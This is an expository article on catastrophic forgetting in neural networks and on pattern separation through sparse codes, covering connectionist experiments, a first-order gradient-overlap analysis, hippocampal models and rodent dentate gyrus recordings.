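# Pattern separation and sparse coding as defenses against catastrophic interference

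## Why learning one thing can overwrite another

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. Psychologists drew attention to it in the late 1980s in small networks meant to model human memory, and it is still a problem for engineers who update large ones. The damage happens in the parts of the network that old and new learning both use, so one proposed defense is to have different memories activate mostly different parts. Pattern separation is any transformation whose outputs are less alike than its inputs. Sparse coding, in which only a few units are active at a time, is a common way to achieve it. Many neuroscientists think that the dentate gyrus, a small region of the hippocampus, separates memories in this way, and several artificial networks are designed to do the same.

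### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation. The connections between units each have a strength, called a weight. To get its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units are usually arranged in layers, with an input layer for the question, an output layer for the answer, and a hidden layer between them. The hidden units have no meaning assigned in advance. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it evokes across a set of units.

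*Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, by McClelland and Jenkins, describes knowledge in such models as stored in the strengths of the connections, and learning as the gradual adjustment of those strengths. The network has no separate place to store what it knows.

Backpropagation is the standard way to make the adjustment. The network receives an input with a known correct answer and produces an output. A loss function expresses the gap between the output and the correct answer as a single number, often the squared difference. Backpropagation then works backward from the output layer and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed a little. These slopes make up the gradient. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the step. The step depends on the current weights and the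 current example, and nothing in the procedure refers to what the network learned earlier.

### Sums with one, then sums with two

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it had learned them all. They then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two, and kept testing it on the first set.

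Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single run through the twos, and to 30% after two runs, when an answer counted as correct if the output was closer to it than to any other answer. Under a stricter criterion, which required every output unit to be within 0.5 of its target, the network got none of the ones right after 15 runs. Barnes and Underwood had found in 1959 that people who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting is called "catastrophic". McCloskey and Cohen tried other learning rates, more hidden units, extra practice on the old material and freezing some of the weights, but none of these helped much.

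Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network, with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and found the same collapse. After one pass through the twos, the network still got an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones problems right, and after five passes it got 2.8. But they doubted that the knowledge was entirely gone. When they retrained the network on the ones together with a new set, the threes, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes. The threes did about as well over those five passes, and the ones pulled ahead only over the first 25. Some trace of the ones had survived in the weights, though apparently a modest one.

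Their other finding has held up better. When they gradually phased new problems in and old ones out, instead of training in strict blocks, the network still got 91% of the old problems right 35 passes after it had last practiced them. They pointed out that children do not learn arithmetic in strict blocks either. But a lot of machine learning is done in blocks, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data), and the forgetting there is as bad as ever. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits as five successive tasks that shared one output layer. Without any defense, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 99.6 percentage points.

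### The first-order rule

A short formula gives the amount by which a small training step on input B changes a network's answer to input A. Most of what follows about sparse codes depends on this formula. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) derives it for a network with a single output.

Write f(A) for the output on input A, and ∇f(A) for the gradient of that output: the list that gives, for each weight, how much f(A) would rise if that weight rose a little. A training step on B changes the weights by

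Δw = −α · L′(B) · ∇f(B)

where α is the learning rate and L′(B) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on B. With squared error this slope is twice the error, so a bigger mistake makes for a bigger step. The output on A responds to every weight that moved, in proportion to how strongly it depends on that weight. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products (the dot product), and the change in A's output is approximately ∇f(A) · Δw. Putting the first expression into the second gives

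Δf(A) ≈ −α · L′(B) · [∇f(A) · ∇f(B)]

This approximation is first-order because its error is of the order of the step squared. The two factors outside the bracket concern only B. The bracket links A to B and is the gradient overlap of the two inputs, which much of the literature calls the neural tangent kernel. If the overlap is zero, a small step on B leaves the output for A unchanged to first order.

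The overlap between the gradients for A and B is easy to interpret when the hidden layer is fixed and only the weights w from the hidden units to the output learn. The output for A is then w · φ(A), where φ(A) is A's representation in the hidden layer. Raising one weight slightly raises the output in proportion to the activation of its hidden unit, so the gradient of the output with respect to w is φ(A). The gradient overlap is therefore the dot product of the two representations, φ(A) · φ(B). If the hidden layer also learns, the overlap includes an extra term.

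In a network with four hidden units, input A might have the code (1,1,0,0) and input B the code (0,1,1,0), so they share the second unit. All output weights start at zero, so both outputs are zero. Training the network to output 1 for B changes the weights in proportion to B's code, so the second and third weights each rise by ½ and the others stay at zero. The weights are now (0, ½, ½, 0). Input A activates the first and second units, so its output has changed from 0 to ½, even though the network was trained only on B.

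If B instead has the code (0,0,1,1), the same correction adds ½ to the third and fourth weights. A uses neither, so its output stays at zero. In general, each unit of correction to B's output changes A's output by φ(A) · φ(B) divided by φ(B) · φ(B), which is 1/2 for B's original code and 0/2 for the new one.

Real training takes thousands of steps on many examples, and one might worry that a one-step rule says little about where it all ends up. Hidekel and Raviv extend it to the whole course of training on a new task. Leaving out an optional penalty on weight changes, their formula for the total shift on the old task is

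Δf(A) = −K(A,B) · K(B,B)⁻¹ · r(B)

Here r(B) lists the errors on the new task before training on it begins, K(A,B) is the table of gradient overlaps between old and new examples, and K(B,B) is the table of overlaps among the new examples. With one old example, A, and one new example, B, the formula reduces to the calculation above, where the overlap between them is 1, B's overlap with itself is 2, the initial error is −1, and A shifts by ½. The formula is exact for a linear readout of frozen features and approximate otherwise. On two standard image benchmarks, the shift Hidekel and Raviv predicted had almost the same direction as the actual shift, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

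The one-step version also applies to language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) bases its analysis on how a single training step on one token in its context changes the model's confidence in another token elsewhere.

### The same half unit, helpful or harmful

Whether that half-unit change is damage depends on the right answer for A. Suppose B is a sparrow, the output means "can fly", and the shared second unit responds to feathers. If A is a robin, its answer should also be 1, so training on the sparrow has moved its output halfway there and cut its squared error from 1 to ¼. If A is a penguin, its answer should have stayed at 0, and the same training has raised its squared error from 0 to ¼. We would call the first result generalization and the second interference, even though the codes, weights and learning step are the same in both cases.

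Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, distinguish transfer from interference by the sign of the dot product between the gradients of two examples' losses. If it is positive, learning either example improves performance on the other, and if it is negative, learning either one worsens performance on the other. A loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the current error (and a constant), so the sign depends on the overlap between the output gradients and on whether the two errors are in the same direction. Riemer and colleagues observe that the potential for transfer is greatest when two examples share as many weights as possible, and the potential for interference is smallest when they share as few as possible, so a network cannot achieve both at once.

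The dot-product test misses the penguin. A perfectly learned item has no error, so its loss gradient is zero. The dot product is then also zero, which the test counts as neither transfer nor interference, even though the next update will change the item's output. The rule for outputs is the safer guide for well-learned material.

Interference also occurs in networks that don't use backpropagation. According to *Perspectives in Memory Research*, the earliest network memories, which stored correlations between input and output patterns in linear units, could generalize to new inputs that resembled stored ones, but their stored items interfered with each other, especially when they were related.

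McCloskey and Cohen's sums are close to a worst case. Their network coded each digit with three neighboring units out of twelve, so consecutive digits shared two units. The inputs 1+5 and 2+5 therefore share the plus sign, the 5, and two thirds of the other digit. The answers, 6 and 7, differ on only two of the 24 output units. Those two units have to give opposite outputs for nearly identical inputs, so a training step that corrects one sum will tend to push the other the wrong way.

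Learning the twos need not overwrite the ones, since the same rule of addition holds for both. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2021) repeated the experiment with a network that adds binary numbers column by column. Its 16 trainable parameters determine which digit to write and which to carry for every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and the error on both sets fell throughout. Every sum uses the same few parameters, which is about as much sharing as a network can have, and training on the twos still reduced the error on the ones. However, Ruiz-Garcia had built the column-by-column procedure into the network by hand. Even then, when he trained it on one random sum at a time, the error on unseen sums rose at first, until the parameters had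 settled near the true rule. Sharing helps once the shared weights express something true of both tasks, but getting them to that point is difficult, and for most tasks nobody can write the rule into the architecture.

### Local, distributed and sparse codes

If overlap causes interference, it matters how much a code's representations overlap. In a local representation, a single unit is active for each input, as in Plunkett's (1988) example in *Parallel Distributed Processing* of one node standing for an entire concept. In a distributed representation, many units are active for each input, and each unit helps represent many inputs. A semi-distributed representation is between the two, with a small subset of units active. In a sparse code, only a small fraction *a* of the units is active for any one input. Semi-distributed representations are usually sparse, and the two terms differ mostly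 in who uses them.

A network with four units illustrates the trade-off between capacity and overlap. A local code, which activates one unit per input, can represent four inputs without any overlap. Activating two units per input allows six codes, but each shares a unit with four of the others.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations, and proposed a measure of it called activation overlap. At the opposite extreme, he described a look-up table, which stores each entry in its own slot, so new entries never change old ones, but it can't generalize to inputs it doesn't contain. Lan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of gradients. A learner that forgot nothing would need zero gradient overlap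 between any two different inputs. A linear readout of a local code can achieve this, but it sacrifices generalization. They instead aim for near-zero overlap between dissimilar inputs and allow similar inputs to overlap.

### Overwriting is not a full memory

Overwriting differs from running out of room, which can happen to any memory of fixed size. French gives the example of Sparse Distributed Memory, a design by Pentti Kanerva with a million storage locations, which writes each item to about a thousand of them. It begins to saturate at somewhat under 100,000 items. Old items then degrade, and the memory can't store new ones either.

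The arithmetic network was far from that point. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums together from the start, the same network learned every one of them, so there were weights that could answer both the ones and the twos. Size did not seem to matter much, since Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. According to French, a single new input can disrupt everything a standard network has learned, even when the network is far below its theoretical capacity.

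In the sparrow and penguin example, the weights (0,0,1,0) give 1 for the sparrow and 0 for the penguin, so four units are more than enough to store both. The training step missed that solution because it used only the sparrow and spread the correction over both of the sparrow's active units, including the one it shares with the penguin. Alternating the two lessons would lead to weights that work for both. Correcting the penguin and then the sparrow again reduces the penguin's error from ½ to ⅛, and each further round divides it by four.

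Changing the codes is one way to stop the overwriting. The other main defenses are rehearsal, which mixes old examples or stand-ins for them into the new training, and weight protection, which limits changes to the weights that earlier tasks most depend on.

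## How a larger, sparser code makes similar patterns less alike

A circuit can change its codes before any learning takes place. It passes each input pattern to a much larger population of units (the expansion), then silences most of them with a threshold or competition, leaving a sparse output. If the wiring is random, very little of the circuit needs to be designed, and simple probability gives a good idea of how far apart the outputs will be.

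### Marr's two theories

The idea goes back to David Marr, a British theorist who published mathematical models of several brain regions around 1970. His 1971 theory treats the hippocampus as a "simple memory" that stores the day's events until the rest of the brain can sort them overnight. Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015) explain in *Memory, modelling and Marr* that Marr assumed events arrive no faster than one a second, so the memory had to hold about 100,000 of them. His model has three layers of cells with random connections between them. The first layer receives the event, the middle layer recodes it, and the last layer represents it with about 200 active cells out of 100,000. Inhibitory cells adjust the firing thresholds to keep activity steady. Cells in the last layer also excite one another through connections that learning strengthens, so when part of an old event recurs, the few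 cells it activates can excite the rest of the cells that represented it.

Willshaw and colleagues argue that Marr's 1971 model does not separate patterns, because activity levels are about the same in every layer. Some textbooks, including LibreTexts' *Episodic Memory*, nevertheless trace pattern separation to Marr's paper. Marr may have meant the middle layer to help with recall, but it may have been unnecessary for that, since a later simulation at a hundredth of the size worked about as well with two layers as with three.

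Marr had made the expansion argument two years earlier, in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969). In that theory, a single output cell has to learn to respond to many different input patterns. Willshaw and colleagues report his estimates that 7,000 input fibers influence the output cell through 200,000 small granule cells, and that 1% to 25% of the fibers (70 to 1,750) are active at any time. Only 0.25% of the granule cells are active, but that is still 500 cells. Later theorists applied the argument to the hippocampus, where the dentate gyrus also has granule cells.

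### Inputs with nothing in common

Suppose two unrelated inputs each get a random code in which a fraction *a* of the units is active. A unit that is active in the first code has probability *a* of being active in the second, so on average the two codes share a fraction *a* of their active units. With 1,000 units and *a* = 0.5, each code has 500 active units, and the two share 250 on average. With *a* = 0.02, each has 20 active units and the average overlap is 0.4 units, with about two thirds of such pairs sharing none.

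LibreTexts measures overlap as a share of all units, which gives *a* squared. That is 0.01% at the 1% activity level typical of the dentate gyrus and 6.25% at the 25% typical of cortex. For interference, the share of *active* units is more useful because, for on-off codes when only the output weights learn, it equals the fraction of a correction to one item that carries over to the other. For unrelated items, that fraction is 50% at *a* = 0.5 and 2% at *a* = 0.02.

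Whether sparse codes are less alike depends on the measure. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices*, point out that the usual definition (outputs further apart than inputs) describes a different computation for each distance measure. The two random codes above show how much the result can vary. By the share of active units that two codes have in common, the sparse pair is far better separated. By correlation, the two pairs are equally well separated, because both overlap exactly as much as chance predicts. By the number of units on which two codes differ, the dense pair is further apart, with 500 differing units against about 39. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis in which some common measures scored a loss of information as excellent separation. A circuit that responded to every input with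 random noise would score well on overlap even though its outputs carried no information about the inputs.

Although the overlap depends on *a* and not on the number of units, the code still needs to be large because a small sparse code has hardly any active units. With 50 units, *a* = 0.02 leaves one unit active, which is a local code with 50 possible patterns. With 1,000 units, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose the 20 active ones, and losing one unit no longer erases the pattern.

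### Inputs that are already alike

The harder case is a pair of similar inputs that need different answers, such as the word "window" in two lists that pair it with different words. Suppose an output unit fires only when ten particular features are all present, and each feature independently has a 0.9 probability of remaining when the scene changes. The two scenes are still 90% alike, but the probability that all ten features remain and the unit stays active is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In a code made of such units, only about a third of the active units would stay active from one scene to the next.

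In general, if two inputs share a fraction O of their active features, and each output unit is active only when R particular features are all present, the outputs share a fraction of about Oᴿ of their active units.

| Overlap of the inputs | R = 3 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Nearly identical inputs keep similar codes, and moderately similar ones lose almost everything they had in common.

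McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, credit this rule to Marr and illustrate it with a string of five letters drawn on a grid of 405 pixels. The letters turn on 112 pixels, or 28%. A code with one unit for every possible set of three pixels has over 10 million units, and the string activates about 230,000 of them, or 2%. Requiring all three pixels to be on therefore makes the code sparser (0.28³ is about 0.02) and reduces overlap. It also multiplies the number of units by more than 25,000, although McClelland and Goddard note that a random sample of the triples would preserve the information.

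The ten-feature unit is an idealization. It assumes that features come and go independently. If all ten belong to the same truck, they stay or disappear together, and the unit's chance of staying active is 0.9 instead of 0.35. Real changes of scene are probably somewhere in between. The idealization also assumes that the unit needs all ten features to be active, whereas real neurons add up their inputs and fire if the total is high enough.

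### Competition gives a graded version

O'Reilly and McClelland (1994), in *Hippocampal conjunctive encoding, storage, and recall*, analyzed a more realistic scheme, which McClelland and Goddard describe in some detail. Each output unit receives connections from a random subset of the inputs, perhaps 5% of them, and adds up the active ones. A winner-take-all rule then turns on a fixed number of the most strongly driven units and turns off the rest. The rule stands in for inhibitory neurons, which fire more when the cells around them are more active and so keep total activity roughly constant.

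In the letter example, each unit would receive about 20 of the 405 pixels. On average five or six of those 20 are on, and only about 3% of the units have ten or more on. If the competition lets the top 2% or 3% fire, the winners are the units with unusually many active inputs. When a tenth of the active pixels change, a winner that had ten active inputs loses one on average. It may gain another by chance, or it may lose its place to another unit. A winner with thirteen active inputs will probably keep firing. A unit needs many of its features at once but no particular one, so it behaves like a softer version of the conjunction.

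McClelland and Goddard put the resulting separation at about what the formula gives for R between 3 and 5, with fewer winners corresponding to a larger R. Inputs that overlap by 90% would then have outputs that overlap by roughly 60% to 70%, which is much less separation than the ten-feature unit suggests. The separation depended mostly on how few units could win. To their surprise, the number of connections each unit receives made little difference.

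### Compressing first and decoding afterwards

Building conjunctions directly from raw input is wasteful, because much of the input is redundant. In McClelland and Goddard's example, all the letters can be drawn from 13 strokes, so 65 stroke units can replace the 405 pixels. Each string activates about 34% of the stroke units, so the code is dense, and similar strings keep similar codes, which makes it a poor format for storing memories side by side. But the stroke units form only 43,680 possible triples, compared with nearly 11 million for the pixels, and conjunctions of strokes separate the strings about as well as conjunctions of pixels.

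They propose that the entorhinal cortex, through which signals from the rest of the cortex enter the hippocampus, holds a compressed code built from recurring components. In their account, the dentate gyrus and its neighbor CA3 then recode it as sparse random conjunctions, which CA3 stores.

The separated code must be converted back into a form the cortex can use, which is difficult because random recoding leaves a CA3 pattern with no obvious relation to the entorhinal pattern that produced it. McClelland and Goddard assign this role to another region, CA1, which keeps its own sparse code of the entorhinal pattern and learns to associate it with the CA3 pattern. They simulated the path from entorhinal cortex to CA1 and back with random forward connections. The recovered pattern correlated with the original at 0.92 under a generous estimate of the code's size, but at only 0.65 under a pessimistic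 one. Starting from the pessimistic case, they let the connections in both directions exploit correlations among the inputs. This raised the correlation to 0.967 but made the CA1 code less conjunctive, and so less well separated. A moderate setting kept the correlation at 0.949 with little loss of separation.

### How many patterns a recurrent memory can hold

CA3 cells send many of their connections to other CA3 cells. When a pattern of activity occurs, learning strengthens the connections among the cells that are active together, and later a fragment of the pattern can excite the rest. Marr's last layer had the same arrangement. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls worked out the capacity of a memory like this, and Rolls (2013), in *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus*, gives their estimate as

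p ≈ k · C / [a · ln(1/a)]

Here p is the largest number of patterns the network can store and still retrieve one at a time from a fragment. C is the number of modifiable connections each cell receives from other cells in the network, and ln is the natural logarithm. The factor k is around 0.2 to 0.3 and depends weakly on the wiring and the distribution of firing rates. As before, *a* is the active fraction. For cells with graded firing rates, Rolls uses the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates, which equals the active fraction when every cell is either silent or firing at one fixed rate.

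Rolls applies the formula to the rat, with C = 12,000 and *a* = 0.02. The denominator is 0.02 × 3.91, or 0.078, and 12,000 divided by 0.078 is about 153,000. Multiplying by k gives roughly 36,000 patterns. A code five times as dense (*a* = 0.1) would store only about 12,000.

The number of cells does not appear in the formula, so adding cells without giving each one more connections would not raise the number of patterns the network can store. Making the patterns sparser does raise it, but the information each pattern carries per cell shrinks roughly as *a* ln(1/*a*). The two effects nearly cancel, so the network stores about the same total amount of information, divided into more and smaller memories.

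Sparse codes delay the point at which the memory fills, but do not prevent it. At Marr's limit of one event a second, 36,000 patterns would fill the memory in ten hours. Rolls warns that overfilling such a network can destroy much of what it holds. He concludes that the hippocampus must forget its contents or transfer them to the cortex, perhaps after days, weeks or months, depending on how quickly new memories arrive.

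### Separation against completion

Up to a point, pattern separation helps pattern completion, the recovery of a whole stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue. Rolls argues that CA3 can complete patterns reliably only if the patterns it stores are very different from one another, because otherwise a fragment of one is also a fragment of several others.

The conflict arises when the circuit separates a cue from the memory it should retrieve. If half of the original features are missing from the cue, the ten-feature unit described earlier responds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the units that represented the event stay silent, so the recurrent connections receive almost no activity from which to complete the memory. An input that is 90% like a stored one might be a new event or a poor view of the old one, and the overlap alone is not enough to tell which.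 O'Reilly and McClelland (2000), in *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies*, describe this as a decision the hippocampus has to make for every input, often from noisy evidence, and expect it to be wrong some of the time.

Learning biases the circuit towards pattern completion. For example, a unit with 20 incoming connections, each of weight 1, might win the competition for pattern A when ten of its inputs are active. Learning then raises those ten weights to 1.5. If pattern B activates five of the same inputs and five of the others, the unit now receives 12.5 instead of the 10 it would have received before learning. This gives it an advantage over rivals that also have ten active inputs but were not active for A. B therefore tends to activate A's units, and codes that the circuit had kept separate become more alike.

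O'Reilly and McClelland (1994) found that long-term depression remedies this when it weakens the connections from silent inputs onto active cells. In the example, learning A would also lower the unit's ten idle connections to 0.5. Pattern B then gives 5 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 10, and the advantage is gone. If B shares only two of A's ten inputs, the drive falls to 7 and the unit is less likely to fire than before. If it shares eight, the drive rises to 13 and the unit probably fires too. The same connections now push unlike patterns apart and pull very similar ones together. The crossover falls at half here only because the two weight changes are equal, but McClelland and Goddard report a similar crossover in the full model, where the output overlap stays very low until the input overlap reaches about 50%.

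### Two routes into CA3

The other part of their solution is that signals from the entorhinal cortex reach CA3 both directly and through the dentate gyrus. McClelland and Goddard use activity levels of 7% for the entorhinal cortex, 0.4% for the dentate gyrus and 2.5% for CA3, all from recordings in rats.

Separation compounds across two stages. If each stage used conjunctions of three features, an input overlap of 0.9 would fall to 0.73 after the first stage and to 0.39 after the second. O'Reilly and McClelland found that completion does not compound in the same way. Because so few of its units are active, the dentate gyrus is bad at recognizing a partial cue and passes a largely wrong pattern to CA3.

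The connections from the dentate gyrus to CA3, called mossy fibers, are few and strong. According to Rolls, each CA3 cell in the rat receives about 46 of them, alongside about 3,600 direct connections from the entorhinal cortex. One mossy fiber can have up to 50 times the effect of a direct connection. O'Reilly and McClelland explain this arrangement by the variance of the mossy fiber signal. CA3 cells compete with each other, so an input affects the outcome only if it drives some cells more than others.

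The rat numbers support this if the connections are random. With 7% of direct inputs active, a CA3 cell has about 252 active direct inputs, and the number varies from cell to cell by only about 15. With 0.4% of dentate cells active, only about one in six CA3 cells has any active mossy fibers, each worth as much as 50 direct inputs. The mossy fibers supply less than 4% of the average drive but about two thirds of its variance, so they largely determine which cells win. Since the set of active dentate cells changes greatly between similar inputs, the set of winning CA3 cells does too.

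Pattern separation gets in the way during recall. O'Reilly and McClelland suggest that the route through the dentate gyrus may dominate when the hippocampus stores a new memory, and the direct route when it retrieves an old one. In their model, CA3 completed patterns better when they left the dentate gyrus out at retrieval. Rolls reaches the same division of labor from his own theory in *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* (2013). He argues that the mossy fibers matter for learning but not for recall, and that the numerous direct connections are suited to delivering a cue but inadequate for setting up a new pattern.

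Something then has to quiet the dentate gyrus during recall, and McClelland and Goddard point out that fixed firing thresholds would nearly do this. A partial cue carries less total excitation than a full experience, so few dentate cells would reach threshold, and the direct route would take over without any signal to switch modes. In their analysis, this worked almost as well as removing the dentate gyrus from recall. But it is hard to reconcile with the winner-take-all rule, under which some cells always fire, however weak the input. The model requires inhibition that adjusts to the input during storage and fixed thresholds during recall, and McClelland and Goddard had no recordings to show whether dentate cells behave this way.

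## Evidence for pattern separation in the dentate gyrus

If the dentate gyrus separates patterns, two similar situations should evoke less similar activity in its granule cells than in the entorhinal cells that drive them. Testing this directly requires recording from both groups of cells, which few experimenters have done. Most of the evidence from rodents supports the theory, although granule cells seem to need days of experience before they separate patterns well. Researchers disagree about whether the human hippocampus separates patterns at all.

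### From entorhinal cortex to CA3

By the usual anatomical estimates, about 200,000 entorhinal cells in the rat project to the dentate gyrus, which has about a million granule cells. These project to about 300,000 cells in CA3. At the activity levels McClelland and Goddard used, about 14,000 entorhinal cells (7%), 4,000 granule cells (0.4%) and 7,500 CA3 cells (2.5%) would be active at once. The dentate gyrus therefore has five times as many cells as its entorhinal input, but less than a third as many active ones. The connections from granule cells to CA3 are also sparse. If each CA3 cell receives about 46 mossy fibers, as Rolls estimates, each granule cell reaches only about 14 CA3 cells.

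Axons from the medial entorhinal cortex, which is rich in cells tuned to location, end on the middle stretch of the granule cells' dendrites (the branches that receive input). Axons from the lateral entorhinal cortex, which responds more to odors and objects, end farther out on the same dendrites. A single granule cell can therefore combine both kinds of information.

Granule cells are hard to excite. Cholvin and Bartos (2026), in *The dentate gyrus efficiently converges LEC and MEC inputs*, put their resting voltage at about −80 millivolts, compared with −70 for the main cells of CA1 and CA3. Granule cells also lack excitatory connections to one another, so they can't sustain each other's firing as CA3 cells do. Inhibition also does much to limit their firing. Active granule cells excite inhibitory neurons, which then suppress other granule cells. Some of this excitation passes through mossy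 cells, a separate type of excitatory cell in the dentate gyrus (mossy fibers are the axons of granule cells). One group of inhibitory neurons acts on the granule cells' dendrites, where the entorhinal signals arrive. Only the most strongly driven granule cells are likely to fire, roughly as in the models' winner-take-all rule.

### A square that turns into a circle

The best-known recordings come from *Pattern Separation in the Dentate Gyrus and CA3 of the Hippocampus* (2007), by Jill Leutgeb and colleagues. They let rats forage in an enclosure with flexible walls, which they reshaped in small steps from a square to a circle. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. Even small changes in the enclosure's shape changed the pattern of activity in the dentate gyrus. Most of the cells kept firing, but their rates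 in different fields rose and fell independently, so different combinations of cells were active together.

Leutgeb and colleagues also compared enclosures in different rooms. In CA3, a largely different set of cells became active in the second room. In the dentate gyrus, the same cells stayed active, but their place fields moved. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus separates patterns in two ways, by changing which dentate cells fire together and by activating different cells in CA3.

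This only partly matched the theory, which predicted that in a very sparse code, two different rooms would activate almost entirely different granule cells. The mismatch probably arose because many of the recorded cells were not granule cells. An electrode outside a cell picks up its electrical spikes but doesn't reveal its type, and since most granule cells are silent most of the time, the cells detected this way tend to be other types.

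A decade later, *Spatial Representations of Granule Cells and Mossy Cells of the Dentate Gyrus* (GoodSmith et al., 2017) and *Physiological Properties and Behavioral Correlates of Hippocampal Granule Cells and Mossy Cells* (Senzai and Buzsáki, 2017) distinguished the two cell types. Both found that few granule cells are active in any one environment and that those usually have a single place field, while mossy cells are active in almost every environment and tend to have several fields. The cells with several fields in the 2007 recordings were therefore probably mostly mossy cells. The change in dentate activity that Leutgeb and colleagues saw was real, but it is weaker evidence about granule cells than it first seemed, and granule cells turned out to fit the theory better.

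### Removing a receptor

McHugh and colleagues (2007), in *Dentate Gyrus NMDA Receptors Mediate Rapid Pattern Separation in the Hippocampal Network*, altered the circuit instead of just recording from it. They bred mice in which only the granule cells lacked a working NMDA receptor, a protein that many synapses need in order to strengthen with experience.

These mice learned normally to fear a chamber in which they had received a shock. The experimenters also put both groups in a similar chamber that was safe. Normal mice soon froze more in the dangerous chamber, while the altered mice kept freezing in both and needed more days of training to learn the difference. Consistent with this, CA3 cells change their firing rates when a normal mouse moves between two similar contexts, and recordings showed a smaller change in the altered mice.

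The deletion removed learning at the connections onto the granule cells but left the large population of granule cells and the inhibition in place. If random wiring and competition were enough to separate patterns, as the simplest version of the theory holds, the mice should have told the two chambers apart. The result fits better with O'Reilly and McClelland's finding that the right learning rule pushes unlike patterns further apart. A mouse can fail to tell two chambers apart for many reasons, so the evidence linking this failure to pattern separation comes from the CA3 recordings.

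### Newborn granule cells

The rodent dentate gyrus is one of the few brain regions that add neurons throughout adult life. Clelland and colleagues (2009), in *A Functional Role for Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Spatial Pattern Separation*, blocked this process in mice, which then had trouble choosing between locations that were close together, but not between ones far apart. How the new cells help is unclear. For some weeks they fire more readily than mature granule cells, which by itself would make the code denser. One proposal is that they recruit inhibition that quiets the mature cells.

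It is also unclear how far this applies to people. *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Drops Sharply in Children to Undetectable Levels in Adults* (Sorrells et al., 2018) found no young neurons in adult tissue, while *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Persists Throughout Aging* (Boldrini et al., 2018) estimated that there were thousands. *Identification of Proliferating Neural Progenitors in the Adult Human Hippocampus* (Dumitru et al., 2025) found dividing precursor cells in adult brains, which favors at least some neurogenesis in adults.

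### Inputs and outputs over five days

Cholvin and Bartos measured activity in both the granule cells of the dentate gyrus and the axons that bring them input. They used a protein that glows when a neuron is active and watched it with a microscope through a small window above the hippocampus. The protein was in axons from the medial entorhinal cortex in one group of mice, axons from the lateral entorhinal cortex in a second, and granule cells in a third.

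Each mouse, with its head held still, ran on a ball to move along a four-meter virtual track. Over five days of imaging, it ran 30 laps a day, switching every five laps between a track it already knew well and one that was new on the first day, with different walls, floor and reward sites. The microscope followed the same axons or cells throughout, for a total of 1,310 lateral axons, 1,389 medial axons and 2,027 granule cells from 23 mice.

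The medial axons were the most active and the granule cells the least. The lateral axons carried little information about the mouse's location or which track it was on, whereas the medial axons carried a lot about both from day 1. About 60% of the medial axons with place fields had unrelated fields on the two tracks, about the same share as among the granule cells. Cholvin and Bartos trained a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates the mouse's position and track from the recorded activity. On day 1 in the new environment, it did about equally well with medial axons and with granule cells. So when two environments are clearly different, the entorhinal cortex has already largely separated them before the signal reaches the dentate gyrus.

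Over the next days, decoding improved only for the granule cells. With 75 granule cells, the decoder needed 14.9 seconds on day 1 to identify the track with 90% accuracy, and 4.3 seconds on day 5. With 75 medial axons, the granule cells' best input, it needed an average of 7.3 seconds and did not get faster. The granule cells also differed more between the tracks in how active they were, and this difference grew over the days, while it stayed small in both sets of axons.

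The improved code was very efficient. Cholvin and Bartos could discard about 80% of the granule cells, starting with the least active, before decoding got noticeably worse. When they discarded medial axons instead, accuracy fell steadily. For a given amount of activity, granule cells provided more information than the axons about both location and track.

### When the environments are more alike

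Clearly different tracks are an easy test of pattern separation. In a second, harder experiment, Cholvin and Bartos used two versions of the same virtual box. The walls and floor were identical. Both versions had the same four objects, a coconut smell, a tone and rewards, but in different places along the track. They imaged 431 lateral axons, 632 medial axons and 650 granule cells in 17 new mice.

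The place fields of the medial axons were more alike in the two boxes than on the two tracks. Those of the granule cells were too, but the increase was much smaller. Granule cells were also more selective for objects. Of the medial axons that responded to objects, 45% responded to more than one, compared with 9% of the granule cells that responded to objects.

This is the best evidence so far that granule cells separate similar environments better than their inputs do, although the decoder identified the box about as well from medial axons as from granule cells. The decoder result matters less here because interference depends more on how much the codes overlap than on whether a decoder can distinguish them, and the granule cells' codes overlapped less. In the earlier example, a decoder can distinguish (1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0) perfectly using only the first unit, but training on one still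 changes the output for the other because both use the second unit.

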